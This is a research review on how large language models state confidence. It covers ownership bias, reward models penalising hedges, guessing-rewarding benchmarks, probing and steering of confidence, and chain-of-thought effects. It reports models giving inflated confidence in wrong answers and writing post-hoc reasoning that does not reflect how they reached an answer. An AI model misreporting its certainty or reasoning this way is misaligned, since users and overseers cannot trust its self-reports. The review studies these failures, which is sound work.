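An overconfident model can still help a reader decide what to check if its confidence is higher when it is right. Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*. They gave open-weight models multiple-choice questions from Arabic medical exams, along with machine translations into English. Stated confidence and accuracy correlated at −.56 in Arabic and −.50 in English, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The English figure is nearly as bad, so Arabic can't be the main reason.

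The paper's text does not specify whether the correlation compares answers, models or groups of questions, so its meaning for a single answer is unclear. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and states about 70 percent confidence, while another is right 30 percent of the time and states about 95 percent. Comparing the two models gives a negative correlation, even if each states slightly higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In that case a doctor should distrust the second model, but would be wrong to prefer either model's low-confidence answers to its high-confidence ones. However, Abouzahir and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across model families, which suggests that it is more than a difference between models.

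Asking the models to explain before choosing an option raised Llama 3.3's accuracy in Arabic from 42.1 to 46.3 percent but cut DeepSeek-V3.2's in English from 62.9 to 45.9 percent. The models often wrote a medically plausible explanation and then picked an option that didn't fit it. The 70-token limit may have contributed, as it left little room for both an explanation and an answer.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) provides a second case among newer models, testing six of them on judging the age of a text's author. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence also differed widely between models, so a confidence score was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

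Small models often state near-maximum confidence on almost every question. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of trivia questions and got 57.2 percent right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was .554, barely above chance. A measure based on first-token probabilities reached .701 on the same questions, and the best probe reached .837.

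### Instruction tuning and the ownership effect

One likely source of overconfidence is instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. It uses example conversations and, usually, human judgements of which replies are better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With token probability as the confidence measure, the average ECE was .062 for the base models and .193 for the tuned ones. Adding the chat format, which marks who wrote each message, raised it to .220. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points over the same steps, but confidence matched accuracy less closely.

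This comparison doesn't show which part of instruction tuning worsens calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues that attributes the problem to training on rewards and finds that training on example answers tends to preserve calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model is surer of an answer because it appears to be its own. They showed each tuned model a question with one of the four options as the answer, either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how confident it was in that answer. They repeated this for all four options. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. The widely quoted figure of 26 percent comes from the method with the largest gap, in which models chose a phrase from "very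 low" to "very high". For Qwen3 30B, the gap with that method was 46 points.

The direction of this bias is surprising because models are known for agreeing with users. The researchers suggest that a model treats having written an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tested, had the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

To fix this, they propose moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely the answer is to be right. This requires no retraining and works with any chat model. On MMLU it lowered ECE by .098 to .261 on average, and the improvement also held for mathematics problems and questions without listed options.

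How much the fix helps a reader is less certain. Three of the four options in the main test are wrong by design, so anything that lowers confidence across the board will improve calibration there. The gap was much the same for right and wrong answers, and the paper does not report AUROC, which would show whether the fix makes errors easier to pick out. Considerable overconfidence also remains. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100 percent, but it added up to 198 to 315 percent when the answers were in the model's own reply, and 135 to 243 percent after they were moved out of it.

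### Rewards for sounding sure

Much instruction tuning relies on a reward model, a second model that scores replies and so steers what the first one learns to write. Developers train reward models on human preferences, and if people like assured replies, the scores may favour them too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and leaving others direct. They argue that a good reward model should rank the results in this order:

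1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, which reverses the last two places in the ranking. Adding the hedge to the right answer also reduced the reward models' accuracy at choosing that answer over a wrong one, by 22.6 percent on average. Training on such scores would reward a language model for dropping its hedges whether or not it was right.

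Fein and colleagues weakened the reward models' preference against hedging by removing a single direction from their activations. The models then favoured direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on those they got wrong, so the penalty on hedging had been masking some information about which questions they could judge. However, the experiment did not test whether the effect carries over to a language model trained with these reward models, and three of the five reward models came from the same developer and training process. The results support the idea that reward models are a cause of missing hedges, but do not show how much of the overconfidence in chat models they explain.

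### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination partly to how the field scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that always admits doubt, and developers who select for high scores will end up with models that guess. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) reports a count in which nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know".

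The argument starts from a proof that base models will make some errors even if their training text contains none. In simplified form:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from false ones in an even mix of the two. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues expect to be small in base models. Birthdays are hard for models because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

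"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Comparing the answers would have revealed the model's uncertainty, but each reply on its own was a date with no hedge.

They propose changing how the main tests are scored, since a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala suggests one point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error loses k points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

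Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical, and it explains some of the evidence better than the rest. It fits the low calibration error of base models and gives a good reason why tuned models answer when they should decline. It doesn't explain why they also state 90 percent confidence. If a test grades only the answer, a model could guess every time, state 20 percent confidence and get the same score. The inflated confidence must have some further cause, such as reward models that score assured replies higher or the internal circuits that produce stated confidence.

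## Where does a model's stated confidence come from?

In open-weight models, researchers can trace how a model arrives at a stated confidence such as "95 percent" by reading and changing its activations. Three research groups published such work in 2026, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile. One found that the number comes from a real evaluation of the answer. Another found that the number is almost unrelated to the model's internal correctness signal. A third found that a small set of components pushes the number upward whether or not the answer is right.

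### Reading and changing activations

At each layer, a model computes a separate list of activations for every token. A mechanism called attention lets the activations at one token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so anything researchers find at a token must come from the text up to that point.

Probes read a model's activations without changing them. Most probes in this work are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the activations. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, which can test whether that direction affects the model's stated confidence. For example, researchers can add a "high confidence" direction and check whether the model states a higher number.

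Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Researchers usually run the model on a damaged input, restore the original activations in one place and check how much of the original behaviour returns. Ablation removes the information in one place, usually by replacing the activations there with their average over many questions. If the behaviour persists, either that place doesn't matter or another place holds a copy of the information.

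Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near 0.

### Confidence stored after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a model computes the confidence it states only when a prompt requests a rating, or computes it while processing the answer and retrieves it later. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with answers it had produced earlier. A line break followed each answer, then instructions for choosing one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon, immediately after which the model wrote its rating.

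The line break comes before the instructions, so the activations there cannot reflect the request for a rating. If they still control the rating, the model must have computed its confidence without being asked.

The first test used steering. The researchers averaged the activations from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and from 25 rated "No chance", and subtracted the second average from the first. All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 when steering at the line break, and at layers 30 to 35 when steering at the final colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, or at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's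 first word.

For the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which hid the answer from the model. High ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence, while doing the same one token later recovered none. Ablating the line break partly disrupted the ratings, which suggests that the model partly relies on it.

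These results did not show whether the line break holds a confidence value or only a description of the answer. To find out, the researchers copied the line break's activations from one question to another. When they copied from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it. Both shifts were larger than the disruption from swaps between questions with similar ratings.

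The last test blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit. Preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21 percent. Preventing the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20 percent, and did so at earlier layers. This suggests three steps:

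1. The line break gathers information from the answer.
2. It holds a confidence value computed from that information.
3. The final colon retrieves the value when the model has to state a rating.

Kumaran and colleagues call this cached retrieval. The direct route from the line break to the final colon appeared only with the short prompt. With the full instructions, which put more than a hundred tokens between the two, blocking that route made no difference. But blocking every later token's access to the line break changed 20 percent of ratings, so the value probably reached the colon through the instructions.

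Five different kinds of intervention provide strong evidence that the line break stores confidence, but much weaker evidence that this is the only route. A recovery of 24 percent leaves most of the lost confidence unexplained, and the researchers describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway rather than the only one.

The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and, in Gemma, for mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams. They held only partly for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes reasoning text before it answers. Patching and swapping activations at the line break changed its ratings, but ablation there had no effect. The reasoning text also carried confidence information, mostly near its end, so the model probably had other copies to use.

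### More than token probability

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence just restates token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10 percent of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38 percent. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question in a separate computation from the one that produced the answer.

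However, the additional information is not necessarily about correctness. Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of .71, compared with .75 for average token probability. Kim and Kang warn that which of the two does better can depend on how researchers measure them, so the small gap means little. But if the extra 38 percent were mostly accurate information about the answer, stated confidence should have done clearly better than token probability.

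In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stored value also helps a model detect its mistakes. They showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma labeled 98 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones as correct. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of .737, while token probability did no better than chance (.481). The activations at the line break reached .892 or .958, depending on the analysis.

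These high figures measure how well the activations predict the model's verdict on its answer, and the model failed to flag two-thirds of its errors. Predicting which errors the model could fix was much harder. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed on a second attempt, the activations predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of only .614, though the best combination of measures taken from the model's output did no better than chance.

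In the follow-up, however, ablating the line break alone did not affect error detection. Ablating both the line break and the last token of the answer impaired error detection more than ablating the last token alone, so the two places seem to hold overlapping information.

### A correctness signal at right angles to confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, started from accuracy instead. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, mostly the base versions. To measure how likely a model was to solve a problem, they had it try 50 times and calculated the share of right answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

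In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at .80 across groups of questions with similar accuracy. Grouping smooths out noise. On individual questions outside the training data, the probe explained up to 55 percent of the variation, which is still good for a prediction made before the first word of the answer.

The researchers trained a second probe to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that told the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below .04 at every layer, which means the directions were almost at right angles.

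A cosine near 0 is weak evidence by itself that the two are separate, since random directions would give the same result and a model can spread one piece of information over many directions. Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, and the stated-confidence probe kept 96 to 99 percent of its explanatory power. When they removed the ten directions most useful for predicting stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 percent. The two kinds of information are largely separate, but the best-matched combinations of the two sets of directions still correlated at up to .40.

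Miao and Ungar describe this as a readout failure, in which the model has the information it needs to report its confidence accurately but doesn't use it when stating a number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model that predicts real-world events. Probes recovered a well-calibrated signal from the model's activations, but its stated probabilities were overconfident.

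### The "reasoning contamination" effect

Miao and Ungar next asked whether the relationship changes when a model has to solve the problem as well as rate its confidence. This time they computed the confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and they computed the accuracy direction the same way. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions rose to +.26 at layer 21. With a joint prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine was negative throughout and reached −.63 at layer 15, meaning that activations associated with higher confidence were associated with lower accuracy.

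They call this the reasoning contamination effect. They suggest that the model's activations reflect how much effort a problem takes, and that the model treats this effort as a sign of engagement rather than difficulty. If so, its confidence would rise on the problems that are hardest for it.

The experiment does not fully support the name. The joint prompt has the model give its rating before its solution, and the researchers used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate them. The directions changed because of the instruction to solve the problem, or perhaps just because of the prompt's different wording and format. The two headline figures also come from different layers, so they do not show one layer changing from +.26 to −.63. The reversal is an interesting finding about prompts, but it is weak evidence about how written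 reasoning affects confidence.

### Steering confidence toward accuracy

If a model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but states a bad one, steering might bring the stated estimate closer to the internal one. Miao and Ungar first found a direction in the model's activations that controls stated confidence. They gave the model the same questions with 11 different notes, some urging caution and others confidence, and compared its activations when it gave high and low confidence ratings to the same question. On mathematics problems, strong negative steering lowered Mistral's average stated confidence from 64.7 percent to 23.1 percent, and strong positive steering raised it to 99.0 percent. A direction found on mathematics problems also worked on trivia and general knowledge, although it changed Qwen's confidence only slightly.

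The correction has two stages:

1. The accuracy probe reads the activations and estimates the model's chance of solving the problem. This estimate becomes the target.
2. A curve fitted on other questions gives the steering strength that produces the target on average. The model then states its confidence under that amount of steering.

The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, because steering during a joint prompt reduced its accuracy. The final confidence value is the average of 50 ratings.

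| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .149 | .037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | .351 | .033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .360 | .107 | 3.4 times |

These reductions are large and vary more widely than the "4–7×" in the paper's summary. But they do not show that the models learned to report their own accuracy, because the probe supplies the number and steering makes the model write it. A developer with access to the activations could show users the probe's estimate directly and skip the 50 steered ratings. The experiment is more valuable as evidence that stated confidence can change greatly while the internal estimate of accuracy stays available. The paper reports the calibration gains only for mathematics problems.

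### The overconfidence circuit

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence in wrong answers. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

The researchers needed a measure that would register small changes inside the model, even when the stated number stayed the same. They used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Their measure is the average logit for a set of high numbers minus the average for a set of low ones:

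D = (1/|H|) Σ z_c, over c in H, − (1/|L|) Σ z_c, over c in L

H contains the high numbers 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and L contains the low numbers 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. z_c is the logit of the first token of the number c. For Qwen on one set of questions, D was 10.05. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a typical high number was about e^10.05, or 23,000, times as probable as a typical low one.

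The researchers then replaced wrong answers with correct ones and left the rest of the conversation unchanged, a method they call truth injection. The correct answer raised D in some cases and lowered it sharply in others. They used the second group to search for the source of overconfidence, because in those cases the model had strongly favored its own wrong answer over the correct one.

To find the responsible components, they estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference between the two versions. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen they were mainly MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. In Llama they also included attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Eight of Qwen's top ten components were the same for all three sets of questions, so the circuit doesn't seem to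 depend on the subject.

Removing the top 3,000 of each model's more than 500,000 connections, under 1 percent, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of D. In the Qwen example, D fell from 10.05 to 2.13. But because D is logarithmic, a typical high number was still about eight times as probable as a low one.

#### Does the circuit respond to truth?

A control experiment changed how the researchers interpreted the circuit. They replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of text. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

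| Replacement | Example | Average change in D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text | board game | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by a similar amount, and the search found mostly the same components each time. The circuit therefore raises confidence in the particular answer the model chose and does not detect whether an answer is true.

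This resembles the ownership effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, in which models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own reply than when it appeared in a user's message. But Zhao and colleagues put all the replacements in the model's own reply, so the apparent speaker cannot explain the drop. The content of the answer must matter too, perhaps because the model would have been unlikely to produce the replacements itself.

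The circuit also covers only part of the problem, because the correct answer sometimes raises the models' confidence through other components. When the researchers searched those cases, none of the top ten components were in the first top ten.

#### Turning the circuit down

Zhao and colleagues used steering to weaken the overconfidence signal in the top ten components while the model rated its answers. They also checked the method on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

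| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE with best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | .492 | .111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | .551 | .103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | .281 | .188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | .570 | .020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | .507 | .088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | .171 | .074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | .647 | .068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQOpen | .626 | .109 |

The gains are smaller on MMLU, where the models were less overconfident to begin with. The table shows results for the best of several steering strengths. The researchers compared these strengths on the same questions, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

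The paper reports no AUROC, so it is unclear whether steering also made errors easier to pick out. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from .5 to .6 improved ECE from .063 to .020 but worsened the Brier score from .146 to .161. The answers were the same at both strengths, so confidence probably moved closer to average accuracy but became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

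Platt scaling, an ordinary correction that adjusts the stated numbers afterward using examples with known answers, gave a lower ECE than steering in all four comparisons the researchers made. Steering still supports their claim about cause, because changing ten components was enough to remove much of the overconfidence, but they do not present it as a better method of calibration.

### Do the findings conflict?

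Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar find that it is almost separate from the model's knowledge of its own accuracy. Their experiments differ in several important ways.

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, base |
| Time of rating | After the answer | Before the answer |
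| Main questions | Trivia | Mathematics |
| Compared stated confidence with | Token probability | Accuracy over 50 attempts |
| Finding | It carries much more information | The two directions barely overlap |

The comparison in the fourth row resolves most of the apparent contradiction. Stated confidence can contain a lot of information that token probability lacks, even if that information isn't a good guide to accuracy. The control experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that some of this information may be how closely the answer matches the one the model itself would choose. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) supports this reading. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the activations after an answer were more closely tied to whether the model would later stand by it than to whether it was right.

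The time of the rating also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) separates two probabilities that researchers often treat as one:

p_question = P(correct | question)

p_answer = P(correct | question, reasoning text, answer)

A model might have an even chance of solving an equation, but if it writes an answer that fails when substituted back in, that answer is certainly wrong. Judging whether it can answer a question is therefore different from judging whether a finished answer is right. The follow-up study of error detection found that Gemma represents these two judgements separately. The direction that predicted whether Gemma would approve a finished answer had a cosine of .007 with the direction that predicted whether it knew the answer to the question. Directions nearly at right angles can therefore reflect two different judgements rather than a failure.

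That explanation doesn't fully account for Miao and Ungar's result. Their accuracy probe and their rating prompt were both about the chance of solving the question, yet the directions still barely overlapped. Timing alone probably doesn't make a large difference either. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ratings given after the answer were better than those given before it in nearly all settings, but usually only modestly. The largest gains were in mathematics.

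Model size alone does not explain the difference either. When Kumaran and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, its ratings after the answer had an AUROC of .65, so they contained some information about correctness. Instruction tuning, the time of the rating and the type of question remain possible reasons. Separating them would require both kinds of rating from the same model on the same questions, together with a single accuracy probe.

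The two accounts are compatible as long as "self-evaluation" means only that the model runs a separate check on its answer, not that the check is accurate. An AUROC of .65 to .71 is better than chance but a poor basis for deciding which answers to trust.

### Does confidence change what a model does?

A model could compute confidence and never use it except to answer questions about confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it affects a model's decision to answer or abstain. Their experiment had four phases:

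1. Models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, and the researchers recorded both token probability and stated confidence.
2. The models saw the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B toward higher or lower confidence on 500 of the questions.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent.

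In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of questions. Its recalibrated token probability from the first phase predicted these decisions far better than the question's difficulty or subject matter did. The model behaved as if it had a soft threshold at about 77 percent confidence, above which it usually answered. The first phase did not allow abstaining, so the decision to abstain cannot have influenced the confidence values.

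The third phase produced the largest effect. Gemma abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence and on 7.0 percent when steered most strongly toward high confidence. The researchers attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of probability between the real answers and the option to abstain, and 26 percent to a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

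This is weaker evidence about confidence than it appears from the numbers. To build the steering direction, the researchers contrasted questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which the preference was slight. The direction therefore partly represents the choice between answering and abstaining, so adding it should be expected to change that choice. The 67 percent figure has a similar problem, since it includes the probability of the abstain option. The experiment clearly shows that the researchers could control abstention through the activations, but it is less clear that they did so by changing the model's estimate of whether it was right.

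A better test would steer a direction specific to stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports that steering such a direction in Gemma 4 after the model answered changed whether it later abstained.

In the fourth phase, raising the threshold made the models abstain more often, but they did not follow the instructions precisely. When GPT-4o was 80 percent confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80. Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

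Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models analysed, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. However, it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. This part of the evidence is correlational, but it raises the concern that a relatively poor guide to correctness may help determine whether a user gets an answer.

### Models and questions outside the tests

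All the experiments that changed activations used open-weight models, most with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The abstention study used GPT-4o only in the phases that needed no access to the model's internals. The leading commercial models may work differently.

The answers were also short, usually a name, a number or an option letter, and the researchers could mark them right or wrong. A paragraph of feedback has no single point where the answer ends, and it may contain several claims that deserve different levels of confidence. The results from Magistral suggest that longer text spreads confidence information over many tokens, which would make it harder to find and change.

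None of the experiments tested social bias or compared questions about different social groups, so it is unknown whether stereotyped answers produce a stronger confidence signal, or whether steering would reduce overconfidence equally across groups. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model could be as confident in an answer based on a stereotype as in any other answer it has settled on, because their circuit did not respond to whether an answer was true.

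## Does confidence shape the explanation, or the explanation the confidence?

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its initial confidence may affect what the reasoning contains, and the reasoning may then change its confidence. The opposed activation directions that Miao and Ungar found don't show which of these happens, because they come from activations before the model had written anything. Other researchers have studied both effects, and also the link from a model's confidence to the hedges in its wording.

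### From confidence to explanation

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and to interpret it that way. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether reasoning text follows a similar pattern. They gave multiple-choice questions, many of them about common sense, to three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They split the process into two stages:

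P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Q is the question, R the reasoning, A the answer and B the model's prior belief about the answer. The first factor is the chance that the model writes this reasoning, and the second is the chance that it gives this answer after the reasoning. Belief could affect either factor, because a model might write reasoning that suits its belief or ignore fair reasoning when it answers.

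Nobody can observe B directly, so the researchers estimated it from the probabilities a model gives to the options when it answers immediately, without reasoning. They measured the strength of the belief by the entropy of those probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with lower values meaning a stronger belief. With five options, probabilities of .90 for one and .025 for each of the others give an entropy of .29, while probabilities of .30, .25, .20, .15 and .10 give .96.

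Their most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on the CommonsenseQA test. When the model's belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, more often stated a conclusion outright (such as "is the most appropriate answer"), and contained less argument against the other options. The reasoning was also more likely to support the option the model had favoured at the start.

A model that is confident and right should repeat its first answer, but when Mistral was confidently wrong, its answer usually stayed wrong after reasoning. The more it had leaned toward a wrong option, the less often it ended up with the right one. How often it followed its own reasoning changed much less, so most of the extra errors arose while it was writing the reasoning.

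This may help explain why reasoning improves answers to some kinds of questions more than others. When Mistral reasoned first, its accuracy fell from 71.1 to 69.0 percent on CommonsenseQA but rose from 21.7 to 34.3 percent on algebra word problems, where prior beliefs are less useful. On a test of questions that depend on unstated facts, reasoning added 3.5 percentage points without the facts in the prompt and 7.4 with them. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since OLMo2-7B gained slightly less with the facts than without them.

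These findings are correlational. The researchers measured the strength of the belief without the reasoning, so the reasoning can't have caused it, but a third factor could have caused both. For example, an easy question tends to get a confident answer and needs only a short explanation. The researchers averaged over groups of questions with similar entropy, which removes noise, so the link is probably weaker for single questions. Their models wrote one short round of reasoning, unlike newer models that go back and revise.

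In a further test that comes closer to an experiment, Wan and colleagues gave one model reasoning that another had written in support of an answer different from the first model's initial choice. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral accepted OLMo2's conclusion 83.3 percent of the time when its own belief was weak and 51.0 percent when it was strong. Mistral's belief can't have shaped reasoning that OLMo2 wrote, so this result concerns only the second stage. However, the researchers did not change any beliefs, so the questions on which Mistral's belief was strong may also have differed in other ways.

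Two other papers describe direct interventions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes replacing a model's reasoning with three dots, or inserting a mistake that implied the opposite answer. If the model still gave the same answer, it had not depended on its reasoning. The paper reports that models often reasoned post hoc on its tasks, settling on an answer before writing the reasons for it.

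*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examines how models judge reasoning that is already written. Some of the solutions in the study contained flawed steps but ended in the right number. The researchers replaced the model's activations at that number with activations from a version of the solution whose final number was one higher, leaving the steps unchanged. The model's activations moved toward treating the reasoning as invalid, and its written evaluation excused or ignored the flawed steps less often. The right answer had therefore caused the model to overlook bad reasoning. The experiment changed the answer rather than the model's confidence, but it implies that a student who reaches the right result by a wrong method may get approval for the method.

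Longer reasoning may weaken the bias. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B showed almost no confirmation bias on default reasoning, which uses rules that allow exceptions. This result covers only one model and one kind of task, but it is a good reason not to assume that the Mistral results apply to models trained to reason at length.

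### From explanation to confidence

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested the opposite direction, whether reasoning before answering affects a model's confidence. They gave seven models the MMLU exam, which has more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, under two prompts. One asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen letter.

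Reasoning raised average confidence in all seven models, more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of that difference could be a ceiling effect, because a model that starts at 90 percent on its right answers can gain at most 10 points. The calibration results are more informative. The last two columns below cover only questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning.

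| ECE | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .11 | .28 | .06 | .21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | .11 | .29 | .06 | .21 |
| Mistral-7B | .31 | .38 | .22 | .29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .23 | .24 | .17 | .19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | .22 | .30 | .14 | .23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .21 | .18 | .12 | .14 |
| GPT-4o | .13 | .11 | .07 | .09 |

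Across all questions, calibration got worse in five models and better in the two GPT-4o models. On the same-answer questions, it got worse in all seven. Accuracy can't change when the answers are the same, so the higher confidence must account for the whole increase in calibration error. For the GPT-4o models, reasoning evidently corrected enough answers to outweigh the higher confidence. Their increase on the same-answer questions was only .02, compared with .15 for the Llama models.

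The model's confidence could rise even when its reasoning was useless. In one question, the model had to choose which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning wrongly listed bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom, but it then correctly chose bradycardia as the answer. It gave that answer a probability about ten percentage points higher than it did without the reasoning. On questions about history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers still rose considerably.

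Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, propose a mechanism they call implicit answer conditioning. By the time a model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually implied that answer, so the answer is easy to predict from the text. Token probability then measures how well the answer fits the reasoning, and it will be high even if the reasoning is wrong. In one example from their study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, the right answer was 2 inches, but the model's confidence in "3 inches" rose as its reasoning moved toward that figure.

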